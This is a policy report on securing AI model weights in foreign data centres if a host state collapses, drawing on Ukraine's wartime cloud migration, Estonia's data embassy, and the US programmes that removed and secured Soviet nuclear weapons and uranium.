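Ukraine needed to save government records that might otherwise have existed only inside the country, since its law had largely kept state data on domestic servers. On February 17, 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament passed a law letting public bodies use cloud services, including ones abroad.

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the Ukrainian ambassador in London and an Amazon executive listed the records to save first, such as the population, property and tax registers. Within days, Amazon was sending in Snowballs, suitcase-sized encrypted storage devices that hold up to about 80 terabytes each. Officials loaded data onto them and took them out of the country, and uploaded other data over the internet.

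Microsoft, which helped move the central government's most important systems, says the work took about ten weeks. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved four petabytes (4,000 terabytes) in less than 45 days. By the end of the year, ministries, universities and companies had moved more than ten petabytes in total, according to Amazon. The law had changed just in time, because a Russian missile hit a government data centre early in the invasion.

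The storage devices made sense because of the volume of data. Ten petabytes would take about 93 days to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, while a one-terabyte model would take 13 minutes. A single Snowball could carry about 80 such models. A developer with permission and a working connection can therefore copy weights out of a threatened country fairly easily. Making sure that no copy stays behind is much harder, and Ukraine had less need to do that because it still controlled most of its territory.

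### Data embassies

Estonia, which borders Russia and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, had prepared for such an emergency years earlier. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to set up a "data embassy", a server room with legal protections like those of an embassy. The room is in a Luxembourg government data centre and holds copies of essential records, including Estonia's population, land and business registers. If Estonia lost its own data centres, it could keep running the state from these copies.

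Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's server room without Estonia's permission, and Luxembourg's courts may not seize the equipment. The two countries needed a special agreement because the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, does not clearly cover a room of servers.

If a US developer's weights are abroad, a similar treaty could stop a local creditor from seizing the servers, or the police from searching them, as long as the host government respected it. The treaty would do little against a militia, and a new government might repudiate it. Estonia could also choose a stable host because the danger was at home, whereas in the Gulf the host is the country under attack.

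### If the host state loses control

No armed group is known to have captured a data centre holding frontier weights, so any timeline is partly guesswork. The timeline below assumes that the developer has a working copy in its home country and can control the foreign machines remotely. "Lock" means making the weights unusable without deleting the files, usually by withdrawing or destroying a key.

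| Stage | Copy out? | Lock? | Erase? | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, days or weeks ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes, and staff can check | Staff can ship some out |
| Fighting begins; power and internet work | Yes | Yes | Yes, and staff can check if they are safe | Moving them is risky |
| Grid power fails; generators run for perhaps a day or two | Yes, while the internet works | Yes | Yes, but time is short | Staff can disable some by hand |
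| Staff leave; machines still run | Yes | Yes | Yes, except on unplugged drives | Nobody is there to disable them |
| Internet or all power fails | No | Only if set up beforehand | No, unless set up beforehand | Out of the owner's reach |
| Armed group enters | Only if still connected | Only if connected or set up beforehand | Only if connected, and nobody can check | The group has them |

Operators may have little warning. AWS had about a day between the start of the war and the first hit. In Afghanistan in 2021, the Taliban took Kabul nine days after capturing their first provincial capital.

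A developer should therefore lock or erase its weights early, probably when fighting begins. If it was a false alarm, the developer can send a one-terabyte model back in minutes, though restarting the service will take longer. The main harm is to customers, who lose access to the model unless another region has spare chips. That would be serious for a hospital or an army that depended on it.

A power failure partly helps, because the unencrypted weights in a server's memory disappear soon after it shuts down, leaving only the encrypted files on its drives. But a drive without power can't carry out an erase command, and if the only key is also on the site, the owner can no longer destroy the key.

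A coup could be worse than a slow collapse, because soldiers might arrive while the machines were running and the staff were at work. The weights would then be unencrypted in memory, and the soldiers could force an engineer to copy them. The developer should therefore be able to lock the weights from abroad without help from anyone on site.

Most of the chips would stay where they were. At 72 chips to a rack, Stargate UAE's first 100,000 would fill about 1,400 racks, each weighing more than a tonne. With a few days' warning, staff could remove or smash some of the circuit boards, but probably not all. Checks on the chips' location might later show where some had gone. The owner might not get back into the site for years, as happened with a nuclear institute cut off by war in Georgia in the 1990s.

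An armed group would struggle to run the whole cluster without its power supply, cooling and engineers, but it could run a one-terabyte model on just two ordinary eight-chip servers. Together they draw about 20 kilowatts, which a diesel generator can supply. The newest racks are harder to run because each needs well over 100 kilowatts and liquid cooling, so the group might prefer to sell them.

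## Removing Soviet warheads and uranium from new states

The most dangerous collapse of a host state so far involved nuclear weapons, not data centres. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 with about 27,000 of them, which were now in four independent countries. Harahan (2014), in *With Courage and Persistence*, a history of the US response, includes this estimate of the strategic weapons, the long-range ones built mainly for a war with the United States:

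| Country | Land-based missiles | Bombers | Submarine missiles | Strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,064 | 101 | 940 | 7,449 |
| Ukraine | 176 | 44 | – | 1,868 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 | 40 | – | 1,360 |
| Belarus | 81 | – | – | 81 |

Nearly a third of these warheads were outside Russia. Ukraine also had about 4,200 tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and are generally smaller and easier to steal.

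Russia kept control of the launch system. In an agreement signed in Almaty, Kazakhstan, that December, the leaders of the four countries gave Russia's president the power to launch the weapons, though he was supposed to get the others' consent first. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus therefore had warheads they could not fire, somewhat like a host state that has encrypted weights but not the key.

Nuclear material had no such lock, and Kazakhstan's government fully controlled the uranium and nuclear factories on its territory (Kassenova, 2022, *Project Sapphire*).

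### The first $400 million

In November 1991, Ashton Carter, a physicist and security analyst at Harvard, warned about 20 US senators over breakfast that a Soviet break-up would be the worst proliferation problem since the start of the atomic age. He told them to think about everything that kept the weapons safe, including the depots, the special transport, the record-keeping and the scientists. He expected only Russia to be able to maintain the warheads properly.

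Two of the senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then got Congress to pass a law that let the Pentagon use up to $400 million of its existing budget to help move, store and destroy Soviet weapons. Some colleagues objected that this was foreign aid, or that Moscow would spend the savings on new weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. President George H. W. Bush signed the law on December 12, about two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. The Pentagon later named the programme Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR).

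The law was ready in time, but the Pentagon spent the money slowly. GAO's *Implementation of the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1992) found that by July 1992 most of the $400 million was still not assigned to any project. Congress then authorised another $400 million. Kelley (1993), in *Soviet Nuclear Weapons*, told the Senate that the Pentagon had committed only about $20 million during 1992. It had delivered 250 surplus armoured blankets and six sets of emergency equipment, all to Russia, and had committed nothing to projects in Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan.

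GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) reports that the Pentagon had authority to spend more than $1 billion by October 1994 but had so far committed $223 million.

Much of the delay came from paperwork that nobody could have done in advance. Before spending money in a new country, the United States needed an "umbrella agreement" with that country's government covering matters such as customs duties and the legal protection of US staff. Each project then needed its own agreement. American agencies also had to agree among themselves. Russia refused to let Americans take part in dismantling warheads because that would have exposed design secrets.

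The slow start did less harm than it might have because Soviet missile officers mostly stayed at their posts and Russia brought the tactical weapons home by May 1992, largely on its own. *DTRA's Denuclearization Legacy*, published by DVIDS, calls the strategic weapons in the other three countries "a formidable challenge".

### Bargaining over the strategic warheads

In July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed START, a treaty to cut their strategic weapons. Under the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, all four successor states took on the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as countries without nuclear weapons. In separate letters, they pledged to remove all the weapons within seven years. The National Security Archive (2014) has published Kazakhstan's letter.

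Belarus needed little persuading to give up its nuclear weapons. Its leader, Stanislav Shushkevich, told the US secretary of state that the country wanted to be rid of all of them after the Chernobyl disaster.

Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, was also willing to give up the warheads, but he wanted recognition in return. In 1993 he refused to sign the umbrella agreement until he had an invitation to the White House. Vice President Al Gore brought one to Almaty that December and asked about the NPT. Nazarbayev telephoned the leader of parliament, and within hours parliament had ratified the treaty by 238 votes to 1. The United States pledged Kazakhstan up to $84 million, most of it for destroying missile silos. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995.

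Ukraine bargained much harder. In November 1993 its parliament claimed ownership of the weapons and agreed to give up only some of them. Two months later the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement. Under it, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads within ten months. Russia would send back 100 tonnes of fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power plants, and the United States would advance Russia $60 million to help pay for it. The United States also offered aid for dismantling missiles and, according to Kelley, had already promised up to $175 million by early 1993.

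Fuel was a good form of payment for Ukraine, which got about a third of its electricity from nuclear power and was struggling to pay Russia for energy. Exchanging warheads for fuel in stages also let each side stop if the other did not deliver. The last warheads left Ukraine on June 1, 1996, and Belarus that November.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine also wanted protection from Russia. In Budapest on December 5, 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar promises. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three powers would seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. If questions arose about the other promises, they only had to consult one another. American negotiators insisted on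 the word "assurances" instead of "guarantees", because a guarantee might have obliged the United States to send troops.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons and money, but the memorandum did not require them to. In 2023 Bill Clinton, who as president had pressed Ukraine to disarm, said he felt terrible about it.

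Handing over the Soviet warheads was probably the right decision for Ukraine in 1994, and it clearly reduced the risk of theft. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep them to deter Russia, but it could not launch them at the time. Its engineers might eventually have found a way, since the country had built many of the missiles, but it would also have had to maintain the warheads without Russian help or Western aid. Moscow might have attacked before they were usable.

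The security assurances Ukraine received are worth much less now, because Russia could break its promises at any time and did so in 2014. Ukraine had used the fuel and aid long before then, so nobody could take them back. A government that gives up something dangerous today would be wise to ask for more of the compensation in advance. Russia also says it has had nuclear weapons in Belarus again since 2023.

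### Forgotten uranium at Ulba

The Soviet army knew where its warheads were, but the country's nuclear industry kept poorer records. Moscow seems to have forgotten about one large store of highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20 percent uranium-235.

The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan had made fuel for Soviet Alfa-class submarines. When the programme ended, about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for 20 to 25 bombs, stayed in a warehouse there. After the Soviet collapse, Ulba lost most of its orders and its employees went months without pay.

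The head of Kazakhstan's atomic energy agency, Vladimir Shkolnik, learned of the uranium in autumn 1992. The country was about to open its nuclear sites to inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, so it had to guard the uranium to IAEA standards or get rid of it. Ulba's director, Vitalii Mette, later said Kazakhstan had offered the uranium to Russia, which turned it down.

In September 1993, Mette told Andrew Weber, a diplomat at the US embassy, and the ambassador, William Courtney, about the uranium, but not how much there was. In December a messenger from Mette handed Weber a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos". The State Department urgently asked the embassy for more details, but officials in Washington then took no further action for a month. Kassenova suggests that they were busy with Ukraine and North Korea, and that nobody had a template for such an operation.

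Nazarbayev agreed in February 1994 to let an American expert visit. In early March, Elwood Gift, an engineer from the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, went to Ulba and took samples from eight of the roughly 1,000 containers. Ulba's analysts tested four of the samples that day with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass, and Oak Ridge then tested all eight. *Analysis of HEU Samples from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant* (Gift and Riedy, 1995) reports an average of 89.62 percent uranium-235, within about 0.7 percentage points of what the plant had declared.

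The tests confirmed how enriched the uranium was, but not how much there was. The Americans had to trust the plant's handwritten record books for the quantity until they could handle the containers themselves. "The whole system was run by paper," said Alex Riedy, who led the technical team, in The Moscow Times' *How U.S. Tackled Uranium Transfer*.

Accounts differ on how well the plant was guarded. Courtney recalled a metal fence, a woman who opened the gate, and primitive padlocks. At the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1994), Defense Secretary William Perry insisted that Kazakhstan had guarded the material properly. Perry was thanking a partner in public, so Courtney's account is probably more accurate. Weber saw packing crates marked for Iran, which alarmed US officials, although the crates may have been for something else Ulba sold, such as beryllium.

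### Deciding where to send it

Jeffrey Starr, the Pentagon official in charge of planning, first considered improving security at Ulba and leaving the uranium there. His team rejected this because the upgrade would be expensive, Kazakhstan could not afford the upkeep, and the United States would never be sure that the uranium was safe, according to *Project Sapphire* (Tirpak, 1995). They decided to take the uranium to Oak Ridge, where it would use about 0.1 percent of the storage capacity. The United States offered $16,000 a kilogram, or about $10 million.

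Russia might have claimed the uranium, and the planes would have to cross its airspace. When US diplomats first asked, a junior official at Russia's atomic energy ministry wanted a share of the money. Gore then wrote to Russia's prime minister, informing him of the plan without asking permission. Nazarbayev phoned President Boris Yeltsin, who promised not to interfere.

The plan was harder to keep secret in the United States, where the law required an environmental assessment that would become public. Starr worried that thieves would hear of the plan and get to Ulba first. By the end of the summer, the number of people who knew had grown "uncomfortably large", he said in the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*.

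### Packing, flying and paying

President Clinton approved the operation, called Project Sapphire, on October 7, 1994. Planners had wanted to fly the uranium out by November 1, before the worst of the winter, but the order came too late.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, once secret, describes what followed. A team of 31 flew in on three C-5 cargo planes, bringing a workshop about the size of a three-car garage. They began repacking on October 14 and worked 12 hours a day, six days a week. The 1,032 containers held about 2,200 kilograms of material, much of it uranium mixed with toxic beryllium. By November 11 the team had moved it all into 448 shipping containers.

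Snow, mechanical faults and outdated forecasts then held up the planes for several days. The first took off with half the uranium on November 20, after Kazakh workers cleared the runway with a jet engine mounted on a truck. The rest left the next day. The planes refuelled in the air so they could fly straight to Delaware, and trucks delivered the uranium to Oak Ridge on November 23.

The report praises the technicians' skill but describes several problems with the operation. It calls their leader inexperienced and says some technicians discussed classified details in the hotel and on open phone lines. The Pentagon had asked for five planes to collect the cargo, but only three were waiting in Turkey, and nobody could explain where the other two were. A plant employee led two team members into a building where a container of beryllium and uranium was on fire. These problems did not ruin the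 operation, though they easily could have.

Clinton gave the order 13 months after Mette first met Weber, and the uranium stayed behind the padlocks until then. Packing and moving it took less than seven weeks from the order.

The airlift cost about $3 million, according to Perry. Harahan puts Kazakhstan's compensation at $15 million to $20 million in cash and goods, including medical equipment, 102 computers and 20 Nikon cameras. A Pentagon source gave a figure of about $100 million in Time's *Sapphire's Hot Glow*, perhaps by counting the $84 million the United States had already pledged for other work. Even $100 million would be a modest price for keeping enough uranium for 20 bombs off the market.

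The exact quantity is also disputed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kilograms, while a Russian official claimed it could only have been about 194. The Americans had physical possession of the material, so their higher figure is far more credible.

### Sukhumi and Tbilisi

In September 1993, separatist forces captured Sukhumi, the capital of Abkhazia, a region of Georgia on the Black Sea. A Soviet-era nuclear institute in the city held a small stock of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Georgia's government could no longer reach the institute, and no country recognised the separatists who now controlled it.

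Russian inspectors did not get back in until 1997, and they could not find the HEU listed in a 1992 inventory. Estimates of the missing amount range from about 655 grams to 2 kilograms. Even the larger amount is far too little for a bomb, for which the IAEA's rough threshold is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, but a buyer could combine it with material from elsewhere.

IAEA experts visited in 1999 and 2002, according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2005), and again in 2005. Before the 2005 visit, diplomats said the agency still hoped to look for missing plutonium or HEU (Charbonneau, *UN to assess Georgia amid atomic security concerns*). One report mentioned 9 kilograms of plutonium, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the missing uranium.

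The 1992 inventory suggests that somebody took the uranium. The institute's director said that everything was in proper storage, and *In Stalin's Bomb Laboratory, Dreams of Preservation* in The Moscow Times mentions a UN inspection that found all the nuclear material in order. The inventory is the better evidence, because inspectors who arrive years later may be unable to tell what left during the war.

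The Georgian government had more success at a physics institute it still controlled near Tbilisi, the capital. The institute had about 4 kilograms of HEU. The US Department of Energy improved the site's security in 1996, but the region remained unstable and was close to Iran. In April 1998 the United States and Britain secretly flew the uranium out, according to the Carnegie Endowment (1998). They took it to Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, after the United States had failed to persuade Russia to accept it.

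### Why the results differed

| | Ulba | Tbilisi | Sukhumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | About 600 kg | About 4 kg | About 0.7–2 kg |
| Government | Willing, and in control of the site | Willing, and in control of the site | Had lost control of the site |
| Inventory | Handwritten, but accurate enough | Small, known stock | Five years old when inspectors returned |
| Destination | Tennessee | Scotland, after a search | None arranged |
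| Money | Several US agencies paid | US and British governments paid | Little use without access |
| Result | Removed in 1994 | Removed in 1998 | Missing |

Three cases are too few to prove much, but control of the site seems to have mattered most. Georgia's government was as willing to protect the uranium in Sukhumi as the uranium in Tbilisi, but it could not get anyone into the Sukhumi site. The United States could not have paid for access without dealing with the separatists. Once the war had started, it was probably too late for an ordinary removal operation.

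Without the 1992 inventory, nobody would have known that anything was missing from Sukhumi. But even a good inventory of one site gives little information about the rest of a country. Perry said in 1994 that, as far as he knew, Ulba's store was the only one of its kind in Kazakhstan. That may have been true of weapons-grade uranium, but starting in 2001 a joint project moved 2,900 kilograms of less enriched HEU from Aktau, in the west of the country, to Ulba and diluted it.

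Arranging a destination quickly is hard because few places are both able and willing to store HEU safely. Oak Ridge was available for Ulba's uranium, but Tbilisi's stayed in place for about two years after the security upgrade. The upgrade was still worthwhile because it gave diplomats time to find somewhere to send the uranium. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that in 2026 Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at Ulba as part of a peace deal.

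Project Sapphire needed only a few million dollars up front, to pay for the team and the planes. Kazakhstan could wait for its compensation, and the last goods did not arrive until 1997. CTR helped because Congress had already approved the funds, so nobody had to request a new law and explain publicly what the money was for.

All these removals depended on having amounts small enough to move by air or rail to somewhere safer, but no such place existed for most Soviet material. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister revealed that the country had up to 1,200 tonnes of HEU, about 2,000 times as much as the Americans took from Ulba. Russia would have to guard it where it was.

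## Securing nuclear sites inside Russia, and what it cost

The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear material mainly by watching nuclear workers and punishing anyone who broke the rules. This system weakened badly in the 1990s. Workers were often paid late, organised crime was growing, and the sites lacked modern equipment for detecting theft. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) cites a US Department of Energy estimate that Russia had 603 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium in forms attractive to thieves. That was enough for almost 40,000 bombs, and one or two people could carry off a container of it.

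In 1993 the Energy Department began working with Russia to secure this material where it was. In 1995 it set up a programme for material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A). The Pentagon helped Russia protect its nuclear warheads, and the Energy Department later did some of that work too.

### How MPC&A works at one site

The Mayak Production Association, in the Urals, was a major producer of plutonium for nuclear weapons. By 2001 the Energy Department had installed interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over the trenches where Mayak stored more than 15 tonnes of plutonium. The site also had new sensors, cameras and alarms, and better communications for the guards.

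These measures are the "protection" in MPC&A. A concrete block only delays a thief, so the site also needs an alarm that goes off early and guards who arrive before the thief has finished. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reports that all four Russian sites GAO visited were working with the Americans to move their guards closer to the material.

"Control" means limiting who can reach the material and making any tampering visible. Staff need a badge to enter, two people must be present when anyone handles the material, and each container has a seal that shows if someone has tried to open it. Radiation detectors at the exits scan people and vehicles.

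"Accounting" means knowing how much material there should be and checking that it is still there. Each of Mayak's roughly 5,000 containers got a bar code, so staff could take an inventory quickly without opening them all. The Americans also supplied Russian sites with instruments that measure the type and amount of nuclear material. Staff could use these to check a container's current contents, whereas Ulba's handwritten books recorded only what someone had once put into each one.

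Installing all the upgrades at a site took two to three years, so the Energy Department began with "rapid upgrades" that could be finished in 6 to 12 months. Workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, and put seals on containers. "Comprehensive upgrades" usually followed over the next 18 to 24 months and included motion detectors, a central alarm station and a computerised inventory. This order works well against burglars, but it left until the second phase most of the defences against dishonest employees, whom the department considered the greatest threat.

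The department also accepted lower standards than it would have at home. It prioritized stopping a lone employee or a small criminal gang over stopping terrorists with explosives, because this let it protect more material with the same money.

### Progress, and how the department counted it

The figures below come from GAO reports of 2001, 2003 and 2007.

| Date | Buildings | Material with at least some new protection |
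|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | 115 of 252 upgraded, 34 of them with rapid upgrades only | 192 tonnes |
| January 2003 | 99 of 243 finished | 228 tonnes |
| September 2006 | 175 of 210 "secured", 51 of them not yet finished | About 300 tonnes |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the department kept revising its list of buildings and the last row includes 15 outside Russia. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reported in March 2000 that most of the buildings with new systems held only small amounts of material. Most of the material was in Russia's nuclear weapons complex, a network of ten cities, where the department had finished work on only 14 of 133 buildings by January 2003.

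In February 2006 the department switched from measuring its progress by the share of material secured to counting buildings, which made the programme look more successful. By that September it had secured 83 percent of the buildings on its list but only about half of the roughly 600 tonnes of material. It also called a building "secure" after rapid upgrades alone, and had finished all the upgrades at only 124 of the 175 buildings it described that way. GAO objected that this could mislead Congress, and the department changed its measure in May 2007, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007).

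Securing warhead sites was a separate effort. By September 2006 the two departments had finished 62 of a planned 97 sites, but 45 of the 62 were temporary sites such as rail transfer points. They had completed only 17 of the 41 permanent sites. Presidents Bush and Putin had agreed in February 2005 to speed up the work, and both departments reported finishing their upgrades by the end of 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service.

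### What it cost

GAO reported in 2007 that spending on site security totaled just over $2.2 billion for fiscal years 1993 to 2006, an average of about $160 million a year. A separate $2.2 billion figure in GAO's 2001 report is the Energy Department's forecast of what MPC&A alone would cost by 2020. In 1995 the department had expected to finish installing the systems by 2002 for $400 million.

| Purpose | Fiscal years | Defense | Energy | State |
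|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing nuclear material (GAO) | 1993–2006 | – | $1.3 billion | – |
| Securing warheads (GAO) | 1995–2006 | $546 million | $374 million | – |
| All threat reduction in the former Soviet Union, one year (Congressional Research Service) | 2012 | $508 million | About $450 million | About $75 million |

The first two rows show money spent, while the third shows what Congress authorised. The third also includes work other than site security, such as destroying missiles and chemical weapons and paying former weapons scientists.

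From 1992 to 2012, Congress authorised $8.8 billion for the Pentagon's programme. The Congressional Research Service puts the total for the Pentagon and the departments of Energy and State at over $13 billion, which leaves roughly $4 billion for Energy and State together.

The Energy Department spent about $685 million of its $1.3 billion directly on security at Russian sites and $132 million on sites in other countries. Most of the rest paid for related work in Russia, such as secure trucks, equipment for guards and moving material into fewer buildings. The department was not allowed to pay the guards' salaries or give them weapons or ammunition.

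### A fuel plant without fuel

In 1993 Russia asked the Pentagon to help it get rid of heptyl, a liquid fuel drained from the missiles it was dismantling. According to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), Russian officials said their storage tanks were full and their commercial space rockets could not use the fuel. The Pentagon spent about ten years on a plant at Krasnoyarsk to turn the fuel into commercial products. In January 2002, when the Americans were ready to test the plant, Russian space officials told them nearly all the fuel had gone into commercial space launches.

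A second project failed a year later. The Pentagon had agreed to build a plant to destroy solid-fuel rocket motors, first at Perm and then, after residents there objected, at Votkinsk, where people also protested. American managers did not list the land as a risk until April 2002, and in January 2003 Russia told them that the regional government had refused the permit. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Construction Projects* (2003) puts the loss at $95.5 million for the fuel plant and $99.7 million for the motor plant.

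Both projects relied on a general agreement about dismantling missiles. The agreement did not require Russia to supply fuel or let Americans inspect the tanks. It also did not mention a plant for solid-fuel motors, so it did not make Russia responsible for finding the land. American officials had trusted Russia to do all three.

The Pentagon's management was also poor. From 1998 to 2003 it left key posts empty in the office that should have overseen the projects, and policy staff with little construction experience ran the projects. The Votkinsk contract covered all the design and construction at once, with no way to end the project when costs rose and the schedule slipped.

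The fuel plant was a waste of money, but it probably did little harm to security, because Russia had used up the fuel anyway.

In 2003 the Pentagon filled the empty posts, divided its projects into three phases, and required a manager's approval before committing money to the next phase. It also began meeting recipient governments twice a year to review what each side had promised. That September, Russia signed an amendment committing it to use American help with the rocket motors.

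Congress also passed a law tightening the rules. Drawing on it, the Inspector General recommended that the Pentagon get every design approval for a chemical weapons plant before committing more than 40 percent of the plant's expected cost.

GAO thought the new controls were a clear improvement, but pointed out that a government can still change its plans or withhold a permit. It also found that the Pentagon had completed 77 projects by June 2005 without formally reviewing any of them afterwards. The Pentagon agreed to start doing so.

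### The store at Mayak

The largest dispute was over a new building at Mayak to hold plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads. Russian officials had said that a shortage of secure storage might slow dismantling, though US agencies could not confirm the shortage. The original plan called for two storage buildings with room for 50,000 containers. In 1996 the Pentagon told Congress that it would pay no more than half the cost, or about $275 million.

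Russia was supposed to pay the other half. By 1999 it had budgeted only about $45 million, and in April 1998 it said it could not contribute much more. The Pentagon then planned to pay for about 90 percent of a single building, at an estimated $413 million, as GAO reported in April 1999. The expected US cost per container had tripled:

- 1996 plan: $275 million ÷ 50,000 containers = $5,500
- 1999 plan: $413 million ÷ 25,000 containers = about $16,500

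Nothing in the arrangement forced Russia to pay its share. The Pentagon's cap on US spending was a promise to Congress, and once construction had begun, the Pentagon had to either abandon a half-built storage facility or pay Russia's share itself. It refused some requests, including a garage, a car wash and a bus station, but agreed to a fire station. In January 1999 Russia accepted $413 million as the limit on the US contribution, and a later law restricted the project to one storage building.

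The Pentagon finished the building in December 2003 for about $335 million, well below the revised estimate, plus $69 million for containers.

The two countries also disagreed about how to verify what went into it. The United States wanted to know that the material came from dismantled weapons, that it was safe and secure, and that Russia would not put it back into weapons. By August 1999 they had agreed on procedures for verifying everything except the material's origin.

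The Americans wanted to measure the plutonium's shape, among other things, to confirm that it had come from warheads. Russia planned to reshape all of it before sending it to Mayak, because the original shapes could reveal secrets about its weapons. Russia refused to let Americans take measurements at the reshaping plant, and offered a more limited measurement and written pledges instead. Without the measurements they wanted, the Americans could not be sure that Russia was dismantling warheads.

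The 1993 construction agreement gave the United States no right to inspect the storage building once it was complete, and did not specify how much material Russia would store there. The agreement was with Russia's atomic energy ministry, although the defence ministry held nearly 40 percent of the material meant for the building.

GAO had suggested in 1996 that Congress link construction money to an agreement on verification. Congress partly did so, withholding one year's funds until the two sides agreed to transparency in principle. The Pentagon reported in August 1999 that they had agreed, and construction continued while the details remained unsettled.

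By January 2003 the United States had lost most of its leverage. When it asked Russia to commit to storing a minimum amount in the building, Russian officials answered that the agreement did not need to be amended because the building was already 90 percent complete. That June the Pentagon threatened to suspend aid to the ministry. The minister replied that Russia planned to store 25 tonnes of plutonium, which would fill about a quarter of the building.

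By July 2003, the two sides had held 17 rounds of talks without reaching a full agreement on verification. Russia began loading the store in July 2006, still without a full agreement.

The designers had expected uranium to fill two-thirds of the containers, but Russia was diluting its surplus weapons uranium and selling it to the United States as reactor fuel. This is better for security than storing the uranium, so the empty space is less of a problem than it seems.

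### Buildings the Americans could not enter

The Energy Department wanted to enter each building to see what was inside, design a suitable security system and check that the site had installed and was using it. In 2001 Russia was keeping American teams out of 104 of the 252 buildings on the department's list, including 73 percent of those in the weapons complex. Russia said it was protecting state secrets.

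This led to some poor results. At Elektrostal, a factory that made naval reactor fuel, the Americans could improve security only for low-enriched uranium, which is of little use for making a bomb. At Tomsk-7, they did not verify what they were protecting, and it turned out to pose little risk. At the weapons laboratory in Sarov, they gave Russian staff equipment to install in buildings the Americans could not enter, and reviewers still thought the risk of theft was high.

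The Pentagon had similar trouble securing warheads. It bought 123 kilometres of fencing, which Russia's defence ministry offered to install itself, but the ministry reportedly made little progress.

The Russian Navy was much more cooperative. It asked the Energy Department for help with its warheads in 1998, and by early 2003 the department had helped secure 33 of 36 naval sites. That January, the US government largely banned aid to sites with deployed weapons because it feared strengthening Russia's military, and the department dropped further upgrades at many of the naval sites.

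Elsewhere, the two sides found partial substitutes for American access. A Russian site could send photographs or videos from before and after the security work, admit a single American, or have its director certify the results. Remote video monitoring later allowed work at some sensitive buildings.

None of this was enough to get Americans into the two plants that assembled and dismantled Russian warheads, which the Energy Department believed held hundreds of tonnes of nuclear material. In November 2004 the department showed senior Russian officials around Pantex, the equivalent American plant in Texas. Russia still refused access, and also turned down help that would not have required a visit.

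### Open gates and broken alarms

A security system also needs people who use and repair it. GAO visited nine upgraded sites for its 2001 report and found problems at three. One left the gate to its central storage building open and unattended during the day so employees would not have to use the combination locks. At another, guards did not respond when the visitors set off the metal detectors. The third kept material in old containers while some of the stronger new ones were empty.

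In the 1990s the Energy Department assumed that Russia would pay for upkeep, but many sites could not afford spare parts or repairs. One site finished its upgrades in 1998 and then kept the Americans out from 1999 to 2002. When they returned, the equipment was in such bad condition that the department had to spend about $800,000 repairing it.

Russia's economy had recovered considerably by September 2006, when a senior official at Rosatom, the state nuclear agency, said the country no longer needed American help. Staff at three of the four research institutes GAO visited around that time disagreed and worried about paying for maintenance. Some American equipment also lacked the Russian certification required for legal use, so the government might refuse to maintain it.

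In 2007 the department expected upkeep to cost more than the remaining upgrades. It planned to spend another $98 million on finishing upgrades and $438 million on helping sites maintain them through 2013. Congress had told it to hand over full responsibility to Russia by January 2013. GAO warned in 2010 that the department was unlikely to meet that deadline, and Congress extended it to 2018.

### The end of cooperation

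Cooperation stopped before then. The main legal agreement expired in June 2013, though work continued under another one. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the United States imposed sanctions. Russia then told the United States that most joint projects in Russia would end by December 31, 2014, according to a Stanley Foundation paper. Since fiscal year 2015, Congress has largely barred the Energy Department from paying for new nuclear security work in Russia.

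GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) examined what the Americans had left unfinished at 25 nuclear material sites. Officials estimated that one site had completed 90 percent of its projects and others less, but the records were too incomplete for GAO to calculate a total. One site had not finished installing guard towers, sensors and several kilometres of fencing. Another lost a $1 million project to move its guards closer to the material and a $300,000 software update for its alarms. The Energy Department had set aside the money for both, but Russia ended cooperation before signing the agreements.

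The sites had become better at maintaining their own security. In the last American assessments, mostly from 2012 to 2014, they received about 50 percent more high ratings for upkeep than in 2010 and about half as many low ratings. American teams still worried about slow guards, too little testing and cameras that were becoming obsolete.

Hardly anyone outside Russia knows how secure the sites have been since. Few Americans have visited them, and Russia refused GAO's request for interviews. Russia has improved its regulations, but GAO could not learn whether the sites follow them. Some of the people GAO interviewed thought Russia was spending enough on security, while others doubted it. Outside experts were fairly confident about defences against intruders but worried most about theft by employees. One thought the security services' tighter control of the closed nuclear cities might have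 temporarily reduced that risk.

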